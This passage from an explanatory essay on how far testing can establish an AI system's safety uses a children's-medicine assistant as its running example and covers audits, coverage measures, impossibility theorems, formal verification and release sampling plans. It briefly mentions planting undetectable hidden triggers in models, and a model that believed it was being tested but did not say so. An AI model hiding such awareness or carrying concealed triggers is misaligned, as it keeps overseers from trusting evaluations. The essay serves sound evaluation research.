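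Suppose the standard is 85% correct answers and she bets that the true figure for her chosen group is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a correct one by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. As in the pharmacist's earlier bets, she needs to turn $1 into $20. Four wrong answers in a row would be enough, turning it into about $51.

The tester can use earlier results to decide which group to examine next, how poor a performance to bet on and when to stop. Whatever she decides, the chance of ever reporting a failure mode in a model that has none is at most 5%. She must fix the standard and the minimum group size in advance, and she can't choose the individual input after picking the group.

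Passing the audit proves much less about a model than failing it. To pass the model, the auditor must reject the hypothesis that her search strategy will settle on a failing group within a set number of rounds. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully do this before those rounds are over, because the search might still succeed. A pass shows that the model has no failure modes only if the strategy would eventually find one whenever one exists, and even then only in the limit of a very long audit.

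The main experiment simulated a model that was bad at chemistry, using a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Auditors who adapted their questions detected the problem much more often than those who followed a fixed plan. Audits with fixed plans often passed the faulty model. These passes were correct in the sense that the audits had found no failure, but they could easily mislead someone about the model. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could confirm it in 15 to 25 questions.

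A second experiment audited a real system that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. A third experiment, with simulated errors in recognizing birds, gave similar results.

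In all these experiments, a failure mode had to make up at least 5% of inputs, and the standard was 83% or 85% correct. The experiments do not show that an auditor could find a group that makes up one input in 100,000. An auditor who writes her own questions also may not know how common such questions are in real use. How much a passed audit proves depends on the auditor's strength, and Zhou and colleagues leave measuring that strength to future work.

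### Can a search beat sampling at rare failures?

Random sampling needs about ten times as many tests to find a failure that is ten times rarer. Kaur says her limit on what testing can show would change if an adaptive search for rare harms scaled better than this. She says the most important open question for her results is whether adaptive search does scale better.

There is good evidence that deliberate search finds more failures for the same effort. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to choose the next test, found more failures than replaying fixed cases on every model that had a baseline for comparison, but it does not estimate failure rates in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of rare outputs. Its method improves on random sampling by repeatedly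 moving effort to unfinished responses that seem to be heading toward a failure.

Needing fewer tests than random sampling at one failure rate doesn't show that a method scales better. For that, the reduction has to grow as failures become rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports reliable estimates from a tenth of the samples. If that tenfold reduction held at every failure rate, a task that took 300,000 random tests would take 30,000, but a failure ten times rarer would still need ten times as many.

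Multilevel splitting can do this when it has a good measure of how close each result is to a failure. With the settings that Parulekar and Liu used on their tiny models, a failure that is a thousand times rarer adds only seven or eight levels to the search, while random sampling needs a thousand times as many tests. But some failures have no near misses leading up to them. If the assistant handles every medicine perfectly except one obscure brand, its safe answers about other brands won't lead the pharmacist to that one.

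She could still find that fault by asking about every brand in a directory. If the directory has 5,000 entries and the assistant always fails on the brand that triggers the fault, 5,000 questions are enough, even if parents mention that brand only once in 10 million questions. The number of questions needed depends on the length of the list, not on how often the fault appears in use. So a search can beat sampling when the tester has guessed what kind of fault to look for. It remains unclear how well a search does when she hasn't.

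Finding some failures quickly can also lead a search to miss others, as in the teaspoon example, and this can get worse as failures get rarer. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a mathematical example with three failure regions, where adaptive methods overlook the third region more easily as failures become rarer.

A direct test would be to plant the same fault in several reference models, so that it appears in one use in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million, depending on the model. Searchers who didn't know the fault would run many independent campaigns against each model, and against benign models to measure false alarms. If the effort needed to find the fault rose much less than tenfold each time the fault became ten times rarer, the search would be more efficient than sampling over that range, at least for that kind of fault. Egler and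 colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues have already run repeated audits on models with known faults, but did not vary how often a given fault appeared.

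## Can covering every kind of input replace random sampling?

A random sample of dosing questions may contain no photographs of foreign bottles because they are rare. To avoid this, the pharmacist could sort the questions into kinds, test at least one of each, and infer that the ibuprofen assistant will handle the others of that kind in the same way. This is the idea behind coverage in software testing. Unlike random sampling, coverage relies on the assumption that inputs of the same kind pass or fail together.

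### What one test per kind can show

Suppose parents' questions fall into 100 equally common kinds, and the pharmacist asks one randomly chosen question of each kind. If the assistant always fails on one kind and never on the others, its overall failure rate is 1% and her test is certain to find the problem. A test of 100 random questions would have a 37% chance of missing it. Now suppose the assistant fails on 1% of the questions of every kind. Its overall failure rate is still 1%, but her test now has the same 37% chance of finding no failures as the random test.

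If p₁ is the failure rate on the first kind, p₂ on the second, and so on, the chance that all 100 tests pass is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀₀)

This chance is never higher than the chance that 100 random questions all pass. So the pharmacist loses nothing by spreading her tests evenly over equally common kinds, and the rule of three still gives her an upper limit of 3% on the overall failure rate. But without the assumption, she learns very little about any single kind from one good answer.

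### Do close variants pass or fail together?

Results from current models show how often the assumption fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related prompts.

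The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The prompts were grouped into 136 families of variants, and on average these models were right on every variant and every try in only 85.8% of the families. All five got at least one right answer in every family, so about 14% of the families produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. A tester who tried one prompt from each family once would see about four wrong answers, although about 19 families can produce them. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

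The score combines repeated tries with changes to the question, so it doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from each. Ordinary questions would probably produce less inconsistency, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is weaker evidence about text.

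### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing defines kinds of input by their settings. Suppose the pharmacist describes each question by the child's age, the language, the form of the medicine and the way the question arrives, with three options for each. There are 3^4 = 81 combinations, but these nine tests include every pair of options:

| Test | Child | Language | Medicine | Question arrives as |
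|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baby | English | Drops | Typed text |
| 2 | Baby | Polish | Syrup | Photograph |
| 3 | Baby | Spanish | Tablets | Pasted letter |
| 4 | Toddler | English | Syrup | Pasted letter |
| 5 | Toddler | Polish | Tablets | Typed text |
| 6 | Toddler | Spanish | Drops | Photograph |
| 7 | Schoolchild | English | Tablets | Photograph |
| 8 | Schoolchild | Polish | Drops | Pasted letter |
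| 9 | Schoolchild | Spanish | Syrup | Typed text |

Four settings can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of options, so there are 54 pairs to cover. Each test covers six of them, so the minimum is nine tests. Testers call a set of tests that covers every pair a covering array. Covering all 108 triples takes 27 tests. The savings grow quickly as settings are added, because the number of tests needed to cover all pairs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of settings, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

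*SeqTG* (2026) describes pairwise testing as particularly popular in industry. Real products often rule out some combinations, and finding the smallest covering array is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case.

The nine tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular options are combined. Babies and drops appear together only in test 1, which is a typed question. An assistant that misreads photographs of drops only when the child is a baby would therefore pass all nine.

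Testers accept this risk because such failures seem to be uncommon in conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported in 2004 that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing assumes this pattern. The code of a conventional program refers to a definite list of settings, but nobody has such a list for a language model. The pharmacist's four settings leave out everything else about a question, including its exact wording.

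In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a covering array misses when testing models that answer questions about pictures. They changed each picture in 20 ways, using five kinds of change (such as blur) at four strengths, and changed the text of each question in 20 ways that preserved its meaning, such as adding typing errors. This gave 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions, and they ran all of them on four small models. One model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained misread characters, but answered "brown" when the two changes were combined.

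Wan and Wang selected the questions that each of two Qwen models had answered correctly both unchanged and with each change applied alone. These were the most accurate of the four models. They failed more than a quarter of the selected questions under at least one combination of changes, but fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests. The table shows the share of these vulnerable questions that 25 tests per question would find, depending on how the tester chooses the tests. A covering array needs 25 tests to include every pair of settings (the kind and strength of each change).

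| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Every pair of settings | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Those that other models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

Covering every pair worked better than choosing at random, but it still missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. Testing only the strongest changes would also miss failures. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed under some other combination. Chance explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests.

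The most effective method was to choose tests using records of where other models had failed. A developer with such records for earlier models can do the same for a new one. These tests find more failures, but like other deliberate searches, they don't directly give a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Coverage inside the network

A tester can also measure which parts of the model the tests use, without listing kinds of input. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This helps little with a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit of the network that computes a number, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In three networks that recognize handwritten digits, all 10,000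 standard test images together covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons.

Low coverage suggests that the tests have left some of the network's behavior unexplored, but later experiments gave little reason to think that higher coverage means finding more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), a study of image networks, compared the coverage of many sets of tests with the number of faults each set revealed. One coverage measure correlated positively with faults in only 3 of 30 configurations. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that searching for inputs that raise coverage uncovers defects less effectively than gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input to push the network toward a mistake.

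Code coverage has a similar weakness in ordinary software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between a test suite's coverage and its effectiveness once they controlled for the suite's size. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and also find more faults, which can make coverage look more useful than it is.

Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures for neural networks, but some have problems too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading measure based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so measured coverage falls even though the tester has tested more. Kim and colleagues also argue that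 coverage and finding faults are different goals. A set of tests made up entirely of unusual cases could find many faults and still leave most normal behavior untested.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried seven coverage measures on language models from BERT to Llama 2, all much older than today's best. For the classification tasks, they made small changes to 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. Some of the changed texts fooled the model and others didn't. If coverage tracked errors, adding the texts that fooled the model should have raised coverage much more than adding the others. On average, the difference was only about 0.3 percentage points. On GPT-style models, for example, one measure rose by 22.1 points with the texts that fooled the model and by 21.6 points with those that didn't.

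The measures were better at detecting variety. They correctly distinguished more varied sets of texts from less varied ones in 26 of 33 configurations, and sets with a better balance of categories from less balanced ones in 30 of 33. A tester could therefore treat low neuron coverage as a warning that her tests are too similar, but high coverage is very weak evidence that few failures remain.

Part of the problem may be that most neurons are unrelated to safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, instead measure coverage of the main patterns of internal activity that a sample of harmful prompts produces. In their experiments, effective attack prompts raised this coverage, while harmless prompts and rewordings of the same request had little effect. This can help a tester choose which attacks to run first. But the tester picks the sample, so the measure may overlook kinds of harm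 that the sample doesn't include.

### Estimating the kinds still missing

A list of kinds is more useful if the tester knows how much it leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next input is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ inputs seen

According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. *STADS* applied it to fuzzing, where a new species can be, for example, a part of the program that no earlier input had reached.

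Suppose the pharmacist reads 1,000 randomly chosen questions from last month's records and sorts them into 60 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next question will be a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. At 50,000 questions a day, about 600 would be of kinds she hasn't seen.

The estimate works however many kinds there are and however common each one is. A kind with probability p is still missing after n questions with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next question is of a missing kind is therefore

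Σ p × (1 − p)^n

where the sum runs over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing this by n gives Σ p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), which is the chance of a new kind after n − 1 questions. For large n, the two are practically the same.

This lets the pharmacist estimate ε, the share of real questions unlike anything in her test, instead of assuming it. In the worst case, those questions would add about 1.2 percentage points to the assistant's failure rate.

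*Assurances in Software Testing* points out that if no error has appeared, the estimated chance of seeing a new kind of result is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose an error, because the first error would be a new kind of result. But the estimate is uncertain. It is zero if every kind has appeared at least twice, even though new kinds may remain. In that case, the zero-failure bound is a safer guide.

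The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts the inputs. If the pharmacist counted every different wording as a separate kind, nearly all 1,000 questions would appear once and the estimate would be close to 100%. If she sorted them only by language, the estimate might be zero. She should sort them by differences she expects to affect the assistant's answers, but this again relies on the assumption that similar questions pass or fail together.

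The Good-Turing estimate doesn't measure how serious the missing kinds are. They might include questions with an unfamiliar abbreviation, which the assistant handles correctly, or questions about a child with kidney disease, for whom ibuprofen can be dangerous. It also doesn't show whether the 1.2% consists of about a dozen kinds or many thousands.

### What it costs to cover many groups

If the model can get some questions of one kind right and others wrong, the pharmacist has to estimate a failure rate for each kind. Wu and colleagues worked out how many tests this takes. They call each mix of inputs an environment, which could be one kind of question or all the questions from one group of users.

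Suppose a tester wants to estimate the failure rate in each of m environments that have no inputs in common, to within a margin of error ε (not the share of unfamiliar questions here). The number of tests has to grow at least in proportion to m/ε², because the tester can't use results from one environment to estimate the failure rate in another. Estimating only the highest of the m failure rates is generally no easier, since the tester doesn't know in advance which environment has it.

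If the environments overlap, one reweighted sample from a common mix q can serve them all, and the number of tests depends on how well q matches every environment. Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch between an environment p and the common mix with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x) − 1)²

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times as common an input is in the environment as in the test. If the two mixes are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. It is large when inputs that matter in the environment are rare in the test. The chi-squared radius, V, is the divergence for the worst-matched environment when the tester has chosen the best possible common mix:

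V = min over q of [max over i of χ²(pᵢ‖q)]

If the environments were points on a map, the best q would be like the center of the smallest circle that contains them all. The number of tests needed is then of the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε.

Suppose 20 groups of parents use the assistant. In each group, a share s of the questions comes from a pool common to all the groups, and the rest are questions that only that group asks. The best common mix then gives 1 + V = (s + (1 − s) × √20)².

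| Share of questions in common | 1 + V for 20 groups |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 50% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| All | 1 |

If the groups have nothing in common, the tester needs the equivalent of 20 separate samples. If they have 90% in common, this factor drops from 20 to 1.8, although the logarithm roughly doubles the number of tests compared with a single group (at δ = 5%).

Wu and colleagues prove that the size of a common sample must grow with V if no environment gives too much weight to inputs that are extremely rare in the test. They don't know whether the result holds without this condition. They also show that dependence on the logarithm of m is unavoidable in general, even when the environments overlap well.

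Overlap also helps when a test finds no failures. Wu and colleagues consider a common mix in which each input's probability is proportional to its highest probability in any environment. For the 20 groups that share 90% of their questions, no question is then more than 2.9 times as likely in any group as in the test, so each group's failure rate is at most 2.9 times the rate in the test. About 8,700 tests without a failure would support a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in all 20 groups, whereas testing each group separately with 2,995 questions would take 59,900 tests.

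The method extends to infinitely many environments if a finite number of them can approximate the rest. The tester chooses a finite set of environments, called a cover, so that every environment is within ε/2 of some member in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to the same set of inputs. An environment's failure rate therefore differs from that of its nearest member by at most ε/2. If the tester estimates each member's failure rate to within ε/2, the total error is at most ε.

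For example, suppose conversations contain 100 messages and differ only in which messages include a photograph. Each message includes one with probability θ, independently of the others, and θ differs between groups of users. Since θ could be any number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many possible mixes. For a margin of three percentage points, about 6,700 values of θ are enough to cover them. These mixes overlap so much that 1 + V is at most about 13. In general, 1 + V grows no faster than the square root of the number of messages.

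## Can a finite test rule out failure on every input?

In a 1972 essay, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program, but never their absence. But he knew of exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the same essay discusses functions with a finite set of inputs, which a tester can prove correct by trying every input.

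Nobody can try every input to a language model. Random sampling can support a claim about the average failure rate, but not about the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, no other way of choosing tests can support a worst-case claim either, unless the tester tries a large share of all possible inputs.

### A hidden run of failures

Their theorem is about a function that takes n bits (zeros and ones) and outputs 1 if it fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. The tester can try any T inputs she likes, but she sees only the outputs. She then has to state how many of the 2^n possible inputs fail, to within M. If

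T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2)

then no testing strategy has at least a two-thirds chance of being right for every function that a small circuit can compute.

Take inputs of 100 bits, a margin of M = 500 and a trillion tests. There are 2^100 possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Now suppose a coin flip decides which of two models the tester gets. One never fails. The other fails on 1,001 consecutive inputs, counting in numerical order from a random starting point, and handles all the rest correctly. The chance that any of her tests lands in this run is at most about

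10^12 × 1,001 / 2^100 ≈ 8 × 10^-16

which is less than one in a quadrillion. Otherwise, she sees a trillion passes whichever model she has, so she has to give the same answer for both. If she says 500 failures or fewer, she is off by more than 500 when she has the faulty model. If she says more than 500, she is off by more than 500 when she has the perfect one. She might as well guess.

The theorem still applies if she performs 3 × 10^26 tests, which would take about 10 billion years at a billion tests a second. Her chance of hitting the run is then at most one in four, so she is wrong with a probability of at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is still more than the permitted third. For a strict worst-case claim, M is zero and the run is a single input, so even testing a quarter of all possible inputs is not enough.

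### Simple models and adaptive testers

Knowing that the model is simple doesn't let us rule out failure. To fail on exactly this run, a circuit only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers, inclusive. The two comparisons of 100-bit numbers take a few hundred logic gates, so a trillion tests is billions of tests per gate. But the run could start at any of about 10^30 places, and each passed test rules out at most 1,001 of them.

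An adaptive tester, who uses earlier answers to choose her next question, does no better. The faulty model has no near misses to guide her, so as long as every answer is a pass, she learns almost nothing about where the run is and ends up asking questions she could have listed in advance. Choosing questions at random doesn't help either. A random strategy is a random choice among fixed strategies, and every fixed strategy does badly against a randomly placed run, so the random strategy must also do badly against at least one particular model.

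### Rare in the test, common in use

If every 100-bit input were equally likely in use, the faulty model would fail about once in 10^27 uses, too rarely to matter. But real inputs are not spread evenly, and users may concentrate on inputs that the test almost never samples.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate can be when some inputs are much rarer in testing than in use. Suppose a certain kind of input makes up one in 10 million test inputs but half of real use, and the tester doesn't know whether the model always fails on it or never does. After a million random tests, any method of estimating the failure rate in use has an average error of at least 11 percentage points in one of these two cases. This minimum error is much smaller if the tester can choose any input and the dangerous inputs are placed at random, because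 they are then, on average, as rare in use as in the test.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant hidden triggers in a model so that they know which inputs are dangerous, but no efficient test of the model's outputs will detect the triggers.

### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, every testing strategy fails against some small circuit, but a trained language model may not resemble that circuit. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, but they haven't proved this. They also leave open whether particular kinds of model have a structure that makes testing more powerful.

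Their example of a helpful structure is the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1. The perfect model, which always outputs 0, is the parity function whose subset is empty. Any other parity function fails on exactly half of all inputs, because flipping one bit in its subset always switches the result between pass and failure. Twenty random tests would miss such a model only about once in a million times.

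The tester can even find out for certain whether the function ever fails by trying 100 inputs, each with a single 1 in a different position. Each result shows whether the function depends on the bit in that position. If all 100 pass, the function depends on none of the bits and can't fail on any of the 10^30 inputs.

Those 100 passes prove this only because she already knows the model is a parity function. The model with the hidden run would almost certainly pass the same tests. A worst-case claim about the ibuprofen assistant needs comparable knowledge, and researchers have tried to get it in several ways.

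### Limits on how fast the output can change

If a small change to the input can make only a small difference to the output, testing one input also limits what the output can be for nearby inputs. Suppose a program calculates a dose from a child's weight, and its safety margin is the maximum dose minus the dose it recommends. An engineer has shown from the program's structure that this margin changes by at most 20 mg per kilogram of body weight, a limit mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. A pharmacist tests every half kilogram from 5 to 40 kg, 71 weights in all, and finds a margin of more than 5 mg each time. Every weight in between is within a quarter of a kilogram of a tested one, so its margin can be at most 5 mg smaller and must be above zero. The program therefore never recommends an excessive dose in that range.

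The number of tests needed to cover a grid of inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input is a number tested at 71 values, a program that takes two inputs needs 5,041 tests, and one that takes ten needs about 3 × 10^18. A large language model represents each token by thousands of numbers.

For image classifiers, researchers can sometimes guarantee that small enough changes to the pixels won't change the label. Text has no equally useful measure of distance. Changing a patient's weight from "16 kg" to "6 kg" removes one character but should change the dose a lot, while a complete rewording may call for the same answer. The outputs of current language models don't change smoothly with meaning either, as *Estimating Tail Risks* showed with reworded queries.

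### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, and a computer can check the proof. One way to verify a neural network is to follow ranges of numbers through it instead of single inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. Doing this for every neuron gives a range that contains every output the network can produce from the starting ranges.

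The ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Suppose a later neuron subtracts two quantities that are always equal, so the true answer is always 0. If a method tracks only each quantity's range, and both ranges are 0 to 2, it gives a range of −2 to 2 for the difference. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid this by treating each neuron's active and inactive cases separately, but 100 neurons can have 2^100 combinations of these cases, as many as there were inputs in the earlier example.

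In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used testing tool, argues that the weights of language models are completely intractable to verify because even a model with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but the speaker considers the result irrelevant because rounding can itself cause errors.

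Formal verification of ordinary software advanced considerably in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines and rule out memory errors for every input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into precise statements of what the code must never do, then proved those statements. It also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

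There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of that size, far more than the number of different texts that any current chat model can take as input. A proof can cover them all because it is based on the code's instructions, each of which has an exact definition.

A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down, so a library proven never to corrupt memory can still return the wrong result. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying what the software should do and modeling it accurately. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that this step needs experts, but the point holds regardless. The pharmacist would find it much harder to specify that an answer must not mislead a worried parent than to specify that a dose must not exceed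 the number in a table.

### The argument over formal guarantees

Some researchers want to go beyond software and prove that an AI system's effects on the world are safe. According to the FAR.AI talk, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model.

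The speaker objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model is accurate enough. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for example, have proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson (2024) similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the starting conditions than any system is likely to have.

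Advocates reply that the limited past use of formal methods is a poor guide to their future. They expect attackers to become much more powerful, which would make strong guarantees more valuable, and AI systems to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. Anthropic's results support the second prediction, but they don't resolve the objection about world models, because there is no complete written definition of a child's body as there is of a processor's instructions.

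The two sides agree more about using AI to write verified software. The FAR.AI speaker is broadly in favor but doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A verified program could check the ibuprofen assistant's doses but couldn't replace its ability to understand parents' questions.

### Restricting what goes in or comes out

A developer can also restrict the inputs until testing or proof can cover them all. Suppose parents have to use a form with 71 possible weights, 12 products and six languages. The form allows 5,112 possible requests, and the pharmacist can test them all. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same request, passing every test rules out failure on every permitted input. But parents can no longer describe symptoms or paste in a discharge letter, so the product has lost most of what made a general-purpose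 model useful.

Restricting a model's outputs constrains users less than restricting its inputs. Suppose an assistant that gives children's medicine doses can show a dose only after a simple backup program has checked it against a dosing table. A proof that the program works correctly then covers every conversation, but it doesn't cover the step that reads the child's weight from the conversation.

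This gets harder when the model writes programs of its own, as coding agents do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who can read each program and take as long as necessary to decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. Even then, no set of rules that a computer can check will approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. One program that is hard to judge searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. It passed all of Pérez-Acle's test runs, which lasted up to a million steps, but a proof that it is safe would also prove the conjecture.

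With a time limit, a checker can answer the question by running the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs, so it can't be much faster than running them.

The gatekeeper can avoid approving any unsafe program if she also rejects some safe ones. She could, for example, approve only programs whose code can't call the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that under any rulebook that never lets her approve an unsafe program, she must reject some safe program about as long as the rulebook. This may be a minor loss, since the hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and they mainly arise when someone designs a program to defeat the gatekeeper.

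### Looking inside the model

An engineer with a wiring diagram of the circuit that fails on a hidden run could read off where the run starts and ends, even after a trillion tests had found no failure. If researchers could read a language model's parameters in the same way, they might find that the assistant multiplies the child's weight by a fixed number and caps the result at the label's maximum. They would then have good reason to trust its answers for body weights that nobody had tested.

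Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working toward a full account of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the past year toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

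One reason for Anthropic's shift is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants to monitor the model's internal activity directly. The team doesn't yet consider its monitoring tools dependable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns another model's activations into a short text, and a third tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activations, but training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6,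 the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked the tool's findings with other methods.

This can help a tester decide how far to trust a clean result, but the tool only describes activations on inputs that someone has run. It can't show what the model would do on an input that produces quite different activations.

Srivastava's calculation for internal probes also estimates only an average failure rate, and it requires inputs that represent real use. A probe is a simple program that reads a model's activations and judges whether the model is in a dangerous state. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time both when the model is in that state and when it isn't. By Srivastava's formula, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. If the probe is right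 only 60% of the time, the formula gives about 25 million.

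## Could a release rule be built on sampling?

A drug manufacturer may release a batch only if the batch meets its specification. A regulator could similarly allow the developer to release the ibuprofen assistant if a set number of randomly drawn questions produces no more than a set number of excessive doses. Quality engineers call this an acceptance sampling plan. Such a rule is feasible for a limit of about 1 in 1,000, but it works only if nobody can change its terms after seeing the results.

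### What the rule has to fix in advance

The zero-failure bound applies only to the definition of failure, grader, mix of inputs and system that the tester used, so anyone who can change one of these after the test can change whether the system passes.

| Choice | Possible rule for the assistant | What could go wrong if it stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A dose above the label's maximum for the child's age and weight | The developer excuses a bad answer as a rounding difference |
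| Grader | A program with a dosing table, plus a pharmacist for answers it can't read | A new grader misses more failures |
| Mix of inputs | Random questions from recent records | The tester leaves out photographs |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 | The limit moves to just above the result |
| Confidence | 95% | A model that fails at 95% passes at 90% |
| Version | The model with its standing instructions, temperature, tools and filters | The developer tests one set of instructions and releases another |

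### Two plans for the same limit

Any plan can pass a model whose failure rate is too high, which harms users, or reject one whose rate is well below the limit, which delays a good product. Quality engineers call the chances of these two errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

Under the simplest plan for a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 answers, a model must answer 2,995 questions without a failure. This plan keeps the consumer's risk at 5% but, like any plan that allows no failures, rejects many good models. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 answers, a tenth of the limit, is rejected 26% of the time.

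A plan that allows three failures is less likely to reject a good model, but it needs about 7,750 questions to keep the consumer's risk at 5%. The table shows each plan's chance of passing a model.

| True failure rate | 2,995 questions, no failures allowed | 7,750 questions, three failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 46% |
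| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99% |

Even under the larger plan, a model with half the permitted failure rate is rejected more than half the time. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer has to aim for a failure rate of at most a fifth of the limit.

The share of approved models that are bad is also a different figure from the 5%, because it depends on what developers submit. Suppose they submit 1,000 models under the larger plan, 900 that fail once in 10,000 answers and 100 with a failure rate exactly at the limit. About 893 of the better models and about 5 of the others pass, so fewer than 1% of the approved models are at the limit. If 100 of the submitted models were the better ones and 900 were at the limit, that share would be 31%.

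### Resubmissions, patches and updates

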